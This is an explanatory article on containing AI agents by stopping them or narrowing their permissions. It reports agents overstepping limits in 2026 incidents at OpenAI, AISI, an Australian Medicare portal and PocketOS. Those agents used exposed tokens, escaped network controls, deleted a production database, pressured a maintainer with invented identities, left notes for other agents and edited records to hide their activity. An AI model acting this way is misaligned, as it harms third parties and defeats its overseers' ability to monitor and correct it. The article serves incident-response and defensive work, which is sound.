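# Narrowing an AI agent's permissions after it has used tools unexpectedly

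## What an agent's permissions are and when its tool use counts as unexpected

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, which let it act as well as write text. Agents search the web, run code, edit files and send requests to other companies' systems. Sometimes an agent uses a tool for something nobody intended, and the people responsible for it have to decide whether to shut it down or let it continue with fewer permissions.

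One such case occurred on 13 May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI. An agent with internet access needed a protein database file to finish its task and searched for it in several ways without success. It then tried to find the file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, using an access token that one of the site's users had left publicly exposed. OpenAI had allowed the agent to use the web, but that permission did not extend to using someone else's token. OpenAI described the episode in its technical report on a much larger incident that July.

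The model in an agent produces only text. A program around it, called the harness, passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. In each request, or tool call, the model names a tool and fills in the arguments, such as a web address or a command to run. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of ways to attack such systems, describes a cycle in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes the call and updates its state, repeating until it meets its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. To act on another system, an agent usually needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of what its holder may do. It also needs outbound access, the ability to send requests from its own environment to other networks, including the internet.

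### Where the permissions sit

An agent's permissions depend on more than one setting. The most visible is the tool list, the set of tools that the harness makes available to the model. OpenAI's research environment could give an agent a command shell, Python, a browser and a package installer, though OpenAI intended some workloads to run without tools or internet access.

The limits on each tool's arguments matter as much as the list of tools an agent can use. A file-reading tool might accept any path on the machine or only paths in one folder, and a payment tool might accept any sum or only small ones. Dehghantanha advises treating the model as an untrusted code generator and validating its output before anything executes it.

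Credentials work differently, because the system that accepts them decides what they allow. If a token lets its holder delete a database, removing the "delete" tool from the agent's list doesn't change what the token allows. Aaron Beardslee, a threat researcher at the security company Securonix, therefore recommends enforcing an agent's limits through the role of the user account it runs under. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Beardslee also describes placing a tool server between the agent and the business system to control access. Both measures apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists least privilege first among its ten principles for managing agents.

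Network rules form a separate layer. OpenAI controlled the network boundary of its research environment apart from the container in which each agent ran, so that two agents with identical tools could have very different reach. The strictest common arrangement is an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks the rest. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute and two US security agencies, recommends one wherever possible, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. (The agencies write "super intelligence" where others write AI because a recent executive order told them to, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported.)

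Finally, an agent may delegate work to other agents and pass them data, credentials or tools along with it. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* contrasts this with older practice, in which responders could assume that a person or program had fixed capabilities. An agent's capabilities change as it gains tools and delegates tasks. A review of what an agent may do therefore also has to cover what the agents it can instruct may do.

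### Granted permissions and reachable authority

Together, these layers make up the agent's granted permissions, which are what its configuration and credentials formally allow. Its reachable authority is larger and includes everything the agent can actually bring about, including by using credentials it finds, software flaws, or shared services. Shared services are systems that many agents or workloads can reach, such as an internal package store.

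Events at OpenAI on 26 May 2026 show the gap opening in three steps.

1. Agents in a research workload had access to the web through a cache that OpenAI controlled.
2. On the web they found six Hugging Face tokens that users had left exposed.
3. They used the tokens to send write requests to Hugging Face and create a repository there, and one agent went on to host a small program on the site.

Reading public pages is among the least harmful permissions an agent can have, and finding a token on one of them does not alter anything. The third step altered the systems of a company that had not agreed to any of this. Anyone reviewing the agents' configuration beforehand would have seen "web access" listed, but not access to other people's Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this activity to the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed in July.

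An operator can read an agent's granted permissions in a configuration file but has to estimate its reachable authority, which depends on what strangers leave exposed and on undiscovered flaws. It also depends on the model. A more capable model with the same harness, credentials and configuration will probably find more ways to act. NIST, NSA and CISA accordingly ask developers to design controls expecting that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Removing granted permissions may therefore reduce the agent's reachable authority by much less than the change to the configuration suggests.

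### Four kinds of unexpected use

Unexpected tool use is the use of a tool, credential or service for a purpose its operators did not intend, whether or not the agent broke a technical rule. It comes about in four ways:

- An agent puts a permitted tool to another purpose. OpenAI's agents held a credential for installing software packages and used it to leave one another notes in the package store.
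- A credential carries more power than its purpose needs. At PocketOS, a software company, an agent deleted a production database and its backups; the chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*
- Somebody leaves access open by mistake. Models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reached outside systems from a misconfigured test environment and treated them as part of the exercise, as Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* recounts.
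- An agent breaks a control. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw in the package store and so reached the internet from an environment that should have kept them off it.

Real cases often fit more than one of these descriptions. The agent that went looking for the protein file used its browser for an unintended purpose, and it did so with a token that a third party had left open. Behaviour alone also doesn't settle which description fits. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that a group of agents had turned a public wiki into a message board. The pages they wrote would look the same whether their operators had given them access to the web, which would make this a permitted tool put to another purpose, or they had needed to get past a barrier first, which would make it a broken control.

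The repair depends on the cause. A flaw needs a patch and an over-powerful token needs replacing with a weaker one, but a tool that worked as designed and was used for the wrong purpose has no defect to fix. Such misuse is also hard to spot. An agent that pays a supplier twice does so with a real employee or system login, so security software registers an authorised user doing an authorised task. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 11% said they automatically block an agent that steps outside its job, while 38% wait for a person to approve the action and 24% just log it.

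The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA use a narrower term, "control incident", for an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. Because the definition includes implicit policies, the notes in OpenAI's package store could qualify even though they needed no software flaw. "Uninstructed" excludes anything an adversary told the agent to do. If an outsider hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them (a prompt injection), the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* treats the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. Responders seldom know that in the first hour, and they may have to restrict the agent before they find out.

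### Incident response when there is no attacker

Organisations already have a routine for security incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current general guidance from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The core of the guidance has four stages.

Detection means monitoring networks, accounts and software, sorting harmless anomalies from harmful ones, and declaring an incident when the facts meet agreed criteria. Containment means keeping the incident from spreading, such as by halting an infected program or moving a machine to an isolated network. Responders usually begin containment before they fully understand the cause. They then remove the cause, in a stage NIST calls eradication, by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and closing the holes the intruder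 used. In recovery, they restore systems from clean backups, change passwords, tighten controls and confirm that everything runs normally. Nelson and colleagues add that containment measures can range from an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours to a permanent change.

NIST's definition of an incident includes violations of security policies and acceptable use policies, so it can cover an agent's misuse of a tool. But all seven examples that follow the definition begin with an attacker, which fits AI badly. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) reports an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's agents, and press coverage is an uneven sample. However, according to *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, published by the Finnish trade publication ETN,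 the security company Check Point also considers hijacked agents a far less common problem than over-determined ones, which meet an obstacle and use a tool they should not. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop, distinguish incidents in which AI is the object from those in which it is the subject. Among the malfunctions in the second group, they list reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by means its designers did not want.

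Each stage of incident response changes when there is no intruder. If the agent used valid credentials through approved interfaces, investigators cannot search for the usual traces of a break-in. They need evidence of what the agent was supposed to be doing, and SC Media's list of such evidence includes the prompt, tool inventory, action log, record of delegated authority and configuration snapshot. Containment cannot rely on disconnecting one machine, because an agent with many connected services may keep acting through them after its host is isolated, as participants in the NIST workshop pointed out. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists revoking credentials and containment based on the agent's authorisation among the areas that need more work.

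Correcting an agent's scope, instructions or model version is enough when the agent has used a permitted tool for another purpose, and in most cases of over-powerful credentials. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells agent governance software, treats this as the remedy for agent incidents generally, arguing that there is no malware to delete. But an agent that has broken a control may also leave changes that responders have to remove. In early July 2026, OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised user account and altered settings that agents had left in the package store, much as a human intruder might have done.

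Recovery is where such an incident differs most from an ordinary security breach. After a breach, the organisation restores its systems and keeps the intruder out, but here the source of the incident is one of the systems it wants to restore. Check Point notes that switching an agent off also halts its useful work, perhaps in the middle of a software migration or a customer's request. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* adds that other services may depend on the model, and that it can be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's IT chief has the authority to stop it.

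This is why responders to an agent incident can leave the agent running, an option they would rarely consider with an intruder. Nelson and colleagues mention organisations that let an attacker continue inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, to gather evidence, but they advise consulting the legal department first and warn that the delay can be dangerous. The reason to leave an agent running is the work it does. Narrowing is a form of containment in which the agent keeps running with fewer permissions. It may end in a bounded role, a written and technically enforced list of the tasks, tools, data and destinations the agent may use. Restoration is the later step of giving permissions back or restarting work.

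NIST has not yet included any of this in its general guidance. In its report on the workshop, NIST concedes that traditional life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a revision in two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

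## Deciding whether to stop the agent or restrict it

Responders usually make their first decision from a single alert, which may show only an indirect sign of the problem. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The cause was an agent trying to get malicious code into a public software project. Nine days earlier, an alert at OpenAI had flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with its internal package store. OpenAI did not link this activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face until the next day.

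### The first hour

Traffic through Tor shows that something on the machine is hiding its connections, but not whether an agent, an intruder or an employee is responsible, whether anyone gave the instruction, or how long it has been going on. Unlike investigators of an ordinary break-in, AISI's staff could read a transcript of what the agent had done. They started within minutes and soon found the agent's proposed code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code.

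Responders then need to know whether harm is continuing. They have time to think if the agent paid an invoice twice and has finished its task, but not if it is still writing to strangers. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents first extracted internal settings from Hugging Face's production systems. Within 26 minutes they had posted working credentials where other agents could pick them up.

Responders also have to check what else shares the agent's access. In that episode, many of OpenAI's research workloads held the same credential for the package store, so restricting one agent would have left the same route open to the others. Agents can also share access without a common credential. During the AISI tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used those accounts, which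 would have stayed open even if the first agent had been stopped.

Responders should copy the evidence before changing anything, because once someone edits the tool list or revokes a token, the live configuration no longer shows what the agent could do during the incident. On 5 July, after finding that agents had taken over the package store, OpenAI's responders took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and then built a replacement. As a side effect, the rebuild cleared the notes that agents had been leaving one another there, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Although the responders had preserved the storage, the leaders of the response did not yet know that the notes existed or why they mattered.

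Preserved files were more useful on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had discovered that agents were storing material in an outside account, and arranged to preserve the files and remove them from public view. Some files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. This suggested that the companies were investigating the same incident.

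The copies also have to be stored where the agent can't alter them. When someone publicly challenged the code change in the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read, but an agent with write access to its operator's logging system might manage to alter the logs.

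### From closer monitoring to a full stop

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four levels of containment for an agent that is still running. Most of the researchers worked in model risk management at Barclays, and many of their examples come from trading.

1. **Closer monitoring:** The agent keeps all its permissions, but the system records more of what it does and a person checks high-risk decisions.
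2. **A block on new plans:** The agent may finish its current task but cannot start another round of planning or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. **Tool restriction:** The system revokes whole categories of tools and, where possible, substitutes safer versions, such as read-only access.
4. **Isolation:** The agent moves to a controlled environment in which its tools return realistic but simulated results, so that responders can watch what it does without any effect on the outside world.

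Termination comes only after these measures have failed, and only for critical violations. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for this order. Shutting down a trading agent halfway through a series of trades may leave the bank exposed to price movements that the remaining trades would have offset. Blocking an agent that oversees risk may disrupt supervision across a whole trading desk.

To choose a level, the framework combines the violation with a score for the agent itself, called the Agency-Risk Index. Assessors rate the agent from 0 to 3 on four criteria under each of three headings: autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much memory and state it keeps between sessions). Each heading therefore has a maximum of 12 points, and the index is the average of the three fractions:

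Agency-Risk Index = (autonomy/12 + adaptability/12 + continuity/12) / 3

The index measures an agent's capabilities and places it in one of four tiers. An agent with 9, 6 and 3 points would score 0.5, at the top of the second tier. For the same violation, an agent in a higher tier receives stricter containment. The index leaves out what the agent's credentials allow, so a simple agent with permission to delete a database could score low. Wang and colleagues suggest that organisations also weigh the context, including whether the agent works in a test environment or deals with customers.

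The evidence for the framework comes from simulations designed around it, in which Google's Gemini models wrote 1,033 scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations but blocked only 58% of the attempts while they were under way, and two combinations of existing tools blocked 12% and 2% of them. The four levels have not been tested on a live agent.

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a different arrangement, which Google is moving towards for its employees and their agents. The paper distinguishes challenges from containments. A challenge holds up one action while the system gathers more information, for example by asking for a justification, a security key touch or a manager's approval. A containment lasts longer and revokes some or all of the user's access. Passing a challenge can lift some containments. For others, the security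 team may interview the user and their manager before deciding what to do.

The paper's main example is SalesGenie, a fictional agent that has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a confidential strategy document. An older system would check the identities and devices involved and let the request through. The new system also checks the work assignments of the user who prompted the agent, and none of them calls for the document. The user must then confirm that they intended the request and, after that, get approval from the team that owns the data. If the user fails these challenges and a slower review of their recent activity finds a suspicious pattern, the system contains the user.

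The first challenge is a good test of whether the agent acted on its own, which responders need to know after an unexpected action. But it requires an available person who knows what the agent is supposed to be doing, and an agent running overnight among thousands of others may not have one. In the example, the system also ends up containing the user, which would do little to limit an agent that had exceeded the user's instructions unless the restriction covered the agent too.

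OpenAI already uses a version of the challenge in Codex, its coding agent. In Codex's auto-review mode, a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, then asks the user to confirm them or blocks them. The July evaluations ran without auto-review. OpenAI later applied it to records from some of those runs and found, in preliminary experiments, that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

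Organisations have so far relied mainly on monitoring, removing access by hand and stopping agents outright. Most intermediate steps are still proposals.

| Response | What the agent can still do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Everything | In use at OpenAI, which monitors models' written reasoning |
| Challenge | Everything except the disputed action | In use in Codex; Valente and Zalewski propose it across a company |
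| Block on new plans | Finish its current task | Proposed by Wang and colleagues |
| Removal of tools or credentials | Whatever its remaining access allows | Done by responders at OpenAI in July 2026; Wang and colleagues propose automating it |
| Isolation with simulated tools | Act without outside effects | Proposed by Wang and colleagues |
| Pause or full stop | Nothing | Used by AISI and OpenAI in July 2026 |

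### How AISI stopped its evaluations

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It did 122 runs across seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents open internet access, which they needed to download tools. Both steps were common in such tests.

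AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would take such actions elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

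In the most serious case, the agent researched the maintainers of an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure one to approve its malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

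Once staff found the code change, they declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations, including runs in which nothing had gone wrong. They had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. AISI also disabled internal access to its most capable models. Over the following hours and days, it checked all 122 runs using automated transcript scans and expert review.

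The response to the alert was fast, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, up to three days earlier. General security monitoring picked it up only because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI said monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

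Stopping everything was an easy choice for AISI in one respect, because no customers were waiting for the evaluation to finish. AISI added restrictions afterwards and applied them to the test environment. It began building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, as it already had for its other evaluations, and decided that staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run, and extra checks that each task can be solved as intended.

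AISI told the companies and the public within about a week. OpenAI said in a statement on outside testing of its models that AISI informed it on 3 August, six days after the alert. On 5 August, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted AISI's technical report.

### The Australian government service

OpenAI took much longer to discover and report an incident that had begun in June. During an internal evaluation, one of its agents was researching public spending on healthcare in Australia when it ran into access restrictions on a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent bypassed the restrictions, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The portal mainly holds spending statistics, and neither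 the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Investigators were also checking whether it had interacted with three other Australian systems.

Nobody had to decide whether to stop this agent, because nobody noticed what it was doing. The portal's own defences also missed it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

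OpenAI says it learned of the access in August, during a wider review of agent activity prompted partly by the Hugging Face incident. It notified the Australian authorities on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access and between ten days and almost six weeks after learning of it. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" and criticised the delay.

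OpenAI had already put the main restrictions on its research agents in place before it discovered the Australian access. On 20 July, in response to the Hugging Face incident, it sharply reduced outbound traffic from its research environment and at first denied outbound access to every workload there. These restrictions may have prevented further incidents like the Australian one. OpenAI reportedly responded to the discovery by notifying the affected organisations and offering them technical help. In late September it also apologised and announced an Australian task force to guard against future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

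The delay matters for containment because the affected organisation may need to replace credentials, close the route the agent used or look for files the agent left behind, and it can't do so until someone tells it about the incident. Australia has since decided to require AI companies to report such incidents immediately, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government plans to introduce the legislation next year. Until then, companies choose whether to disclose an incident, although both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report.

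### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI changed what its responders should do when they are unsure whether an alert is real. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the new procedure on 18 August, and OpenAI's later technical report gives more detail. Automated monitors read a model's tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. When they find concerning activity, OpenAI aims to notify safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

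The new rule favours pausing a run when there is doubt. Before the rule, on 27 June, on-call staff at OpenAI traced an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop. Under the new rule, knowing which evaluation caused a severe alert would not be enough to let the run continue.

Together, the notification target and the investigation limit could allow an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause. Agents obtained and shared Hugging Face's credentials in 26 minutes, less than half that time. The rule therefore works best when the alert comes well before serious harm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

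That estimate comes from running the monitors on an incident that OpenAI had already studied, and OpenAI had tuned them to catch the kinds of behaviour involved. Chain-of-thought monitoring is also limited because, as Fortune noted, researchers have found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its actual motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

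The rule also depends on people acting in time. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it pages don't respond promptly, and eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems. It has also promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

A separate project would let responders halt whole classes of work by choosing a type of workload, agent or evaluation. The July response shows why they would want this, since someone who decides to stop an agent may first have to find many copies of it. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test the agents had been taking, from running anywhere in the company. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible. They then found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July,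 nine days after the first containment measures.

### Weighing a stop against a restriction

False alarms are the main argument against stopping first, and they become more numerous as more runs are monitored. OpenAI's reviews after the July incident covered millions of runs. A monitor that wrongly raised a severe alert once in every 100,000 runs would produce ten false alarms per million, and each would cause a pause unless someone could clear it in time. If most alerts were false, responders might start clearing alerts out of habit.

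Wang and colleagues, by contrast, would rather miss an occasional violation than wrongly halt a workflow, which they argue often harms a business more. One part of MI9 checks whether an agent's actions occur in a permitted order, for example whether a manager has approved a bank transfer. When records arrive too late to be sorted properly, the checker may miss a violation, but it is designed not to halt legitimate work. Their argument is plausible for an agent handling routine transactions that staff can reverse, but much less so for an agent with the hacking skills that AISI and OpenAI were testing.

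A long stop can be expensive, even in research. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays. OpenAI was responding to a confirmed incident. Pausing one evaluation for a few hours while someone reads the transcript should cost far less.

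The risk of losing evidence is a fairly weak reason to keep an agent running. Ending a process can destroy whatever exists only in its memory, and Wang and colleagues warn that an abrupt shutdown may corrupt the agent's state. Responders also lose the chance to see what the agent would have done next. But AISI stopped everything within an hour and could still review all 122 runs because it had the transcripts. An agent left running can also destroy evidence, as AISI's did when it edited its activity on GitHub. Where the software allows it, responders can stop the agent without losing evidence by freezing its machine and copying it before shutting anything down.

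The choice between stopping the agent and restricting it depends on how much work each would lose and how much harm the restriction would prevent. Suppose responders think there is a 5% chance that an alert is real, and that a real incident would cause 1,000 units of harm if the agent carried on. The expected harm is 50 units. If stopping the agent loses work worth 10 units and restricting it loses work worth 2, restricting is better only if it lets through less than 8 units of expected harm, so it must prevent more than 84% of the original 50.

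Stopping a trading agent in the middle of a transaction might do more harm than letting it continue, in which case a restriction would be better even if it prevented nothing. Stopping an agent during an evaluation may disrupt almost nothing, so a restriction would be hard to justify. Most workplace cases fall between these two, and the choice depends on what share of the harm a restriction would prevent. Responders can rarely estimate that share in the first hour, because they know which permissions they are removing but not what else the agent can reach.

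## How permissions are removed, and what removal misses

Even the person who set up an agent's access may misjudge what it can reach. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The agent used a token that the company's founder, Jer Crane, had created for managing web domains.

### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, used for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosts PocketOS. The agent looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the production volume in nine seconds.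 This also erased the volume's backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had any record of their bookings.

Crane says he did not know the token could delete anything, and that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers could create a token for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and could limit a project token to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest choice produced a token with more access than the work required.

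Railway and Crane disagree less than they seem to, because Railway's levels limit where a token works, while Crane also wanted to limit what a token could do. Railway did offer finer permissions, but through a login system meant for third-party apps. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have saved the production database, though it might still have let the agent delete volumes in staging.

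Railway customers who deleted a volume from the dashboard could undo it for 48 hours, but a request through the API, the interface that other programs use, deleted the volume at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer, who had lost a database on 13 April, that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

More than 30 hours after the PocketOS deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) that Railway restored everything within 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in contact with Crane. The company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Railway then changed the API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, and also delayed the deletion of backups. These changes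 didn't reduce the token's permissions, but they gave customers two days to undo a deletion.

PocketOS's own restrictions are less clear. Crane showed an interviewer what he had changed, but ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* doesn't describe the changes. When the data was restored, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented on their part in the deletion.

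### Where responders can cut access

Responders can restrict an agent's tools, the arguments those tools accept, its credentials, its data access, its outbound access or the authority it has passed to other agents.

The quickest way to narrow an agent's permissions is usually to delete a tool from the harness's tool list. The agent then can't call that tool again, provided the harness checks every call against the current list. If the harness loads the list only when a session starts, running sessions keep the deleted tool until they end. The agent may also have another tool that does the same job. The PocketOS agent, for example, didn't need a deletion tool because it could send a request to Railway from the command line.

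Tightening the rules on a tool's arguments lets the agent keep doing more of its work than removing the tool would. For instance, a payment tool can stay available with a $100 limit. The limit applies from the next call, so it doesn't affect a payment the bank has already accepted. Argument rules also work poorly for general tools such as a command shell, where many different commands have the same effect.

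To remove a credential, the responder has to revoke it at the system that accepts it, which can take only minutes. The UK Ministry of Justice (2025) logged its response to a leak of several secrets, which did not involve an AI agent. The team revoked a GitHub token and confirmed that it no longer worked by trying to use it. They checked the audit log for unexpected use and took ten minutes to destroy a database and the service account (an account that programs use to log in). They purged the code's history that evening, but the last traces came off GitHub's site only the next day, after a request to its support staff.

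Issuing a new credential doesn't necessarily cancel the old one. When customers of Prisma, a database host, create a new connection string, the old one keeps working, as Datta warns in *Railway's security incident* (2026). Revocation may also have to wait for the person who created the credential. Until November 2026, only the creator of a Railway workspace token could see or revoke it. Workspace administrators can now do both, according to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026).

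Limits on data can apply from the agent's next query. A responder might make the agent's access to a database read-only or hide the tables it doesn't need. Some services don't allow this. A Prisma connection string, for example, lets its holder read and write the whole database, so a responder would have to take the string away or put another program between the agent and the database. Whatever the agent has already read stays in its working context, saved memory or files.

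A new network rule blocks new connections as soon as the firewall applies it, but connections that are already open may last until one side closes them. The agent may still be able to reach outside the boundary through shared services inside it, and the rule can't stop anything the agent has set up elsewhere. In May, one of OpenAI's agents hosted a small program on Hugging Face, and closing OpenAI's own network would not have shut that program down.

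If the agent has handed work to child agents, responders can cancel the children's credentials too, but only if they know the children exist. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing design that avoids this problem by requiring the parent agent to prove regularly that it is still running. When the proofs stop, its children's credentials lapse. If a proof is due every five minutes, a child could outlive its parent by roughly five minutes, a period known as the zombie window.

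### What keeps running after the cut

Responders can confirm that they have removed an agent's authority in one place and still miss authority that has moved to another. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives roughly this example. An agent reserves something with an outside supplier and queues a message asking another program to complete the order. Responders then cancel the agent's task, revoke its token and confirm that its process has exited. All three steps succeed, but the other program still completes the order because the queue had already accepted the message.

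The table adapts Zhu and Wang's comparison of what each sign of success proves.

| What responders see | What it confirms | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepts a cancellation request | The task received the request, or tried to act on it | Subtasks, prepared actions and messages already sent can take effect |
| The agent's process exits | That process has stopped | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and other credentials keep working |
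| The issuer revokes a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, saved permission checks and accepted work remain |
| A service reports no unfinished work | That service's own queue is clear | A message on its way from another service can still arrive |

Revoking a token stops new logins but often leaves running sessions active, because a service may check the token only at login and then trust the session for hours. Responders have to end those sessions separately.

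Revoking an agent's main credential can leave other tokens working, because the agent may have used that credential to create them and the issuer may treat each one as independent. Scheduled jobs are easier to overlook, because a job due at 3 a.m. on Sunday has no running process for responders to find on Friday afternoon.

If responders revoke a key that the agent shares with other programs, those programs may stop working too. If they delete only the agent's copy, the key still works for anyone who has another copy, including other agents. Automation can reduce the disruption of replacing a shared credential. For example, when a customer changes a database password, Railway redeploys the running services that refer to it through Railway's settings, but it can't do that for a program that stores the password somewhere else.

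Notes and secrets in shared storage can outlast the agents that wrote them. At the UK AI Security Institute, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had described in public messages. Responders therefore have to search everywhere the agent could write, and if they find a secret, they have to replace it as well as delete the note.

To close these gaps, Zhu and Wang propose two steps. The operator first retires the agent's authority at its source, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every service that could carry out a harmful action then blocks requests that rely on the retired authority, including those already in transit. Services also have to account for anything they accepted before the block.

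The researchers tested this in a small simulation with no outside providers. An already scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that retired the authority but added no barrier. In both runs that retired the authority and added the barrier, the barrier blocked the action. It also held after a restart and against an outdated process. With so few runs, all designed by the researchers, the test shows that the logic works but not how often real agents leave such actions behind.

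The method has three possible verdicts: the authority is gone, it is still active, or nobody can tell. If an outside service offers no way to check, the verdict remains "nobody can tell" however long responders wait. This rule makes sense for any response, because an hour of inactivity from a scheduled job is no evidence that someone has removed it.

### A test for whether the restriction works

A restriction works if the agent can no longer bring about the harm that responders are worried about. To state this exactly, let P be the set of permissions that remain after the restriction. R(P) is the agent's reachable authority given those permissions, and H is the set of harmful outcomes. The restriction succeeds only if R(P) and H have nothing in common:

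R(P) ∩ H = ∅

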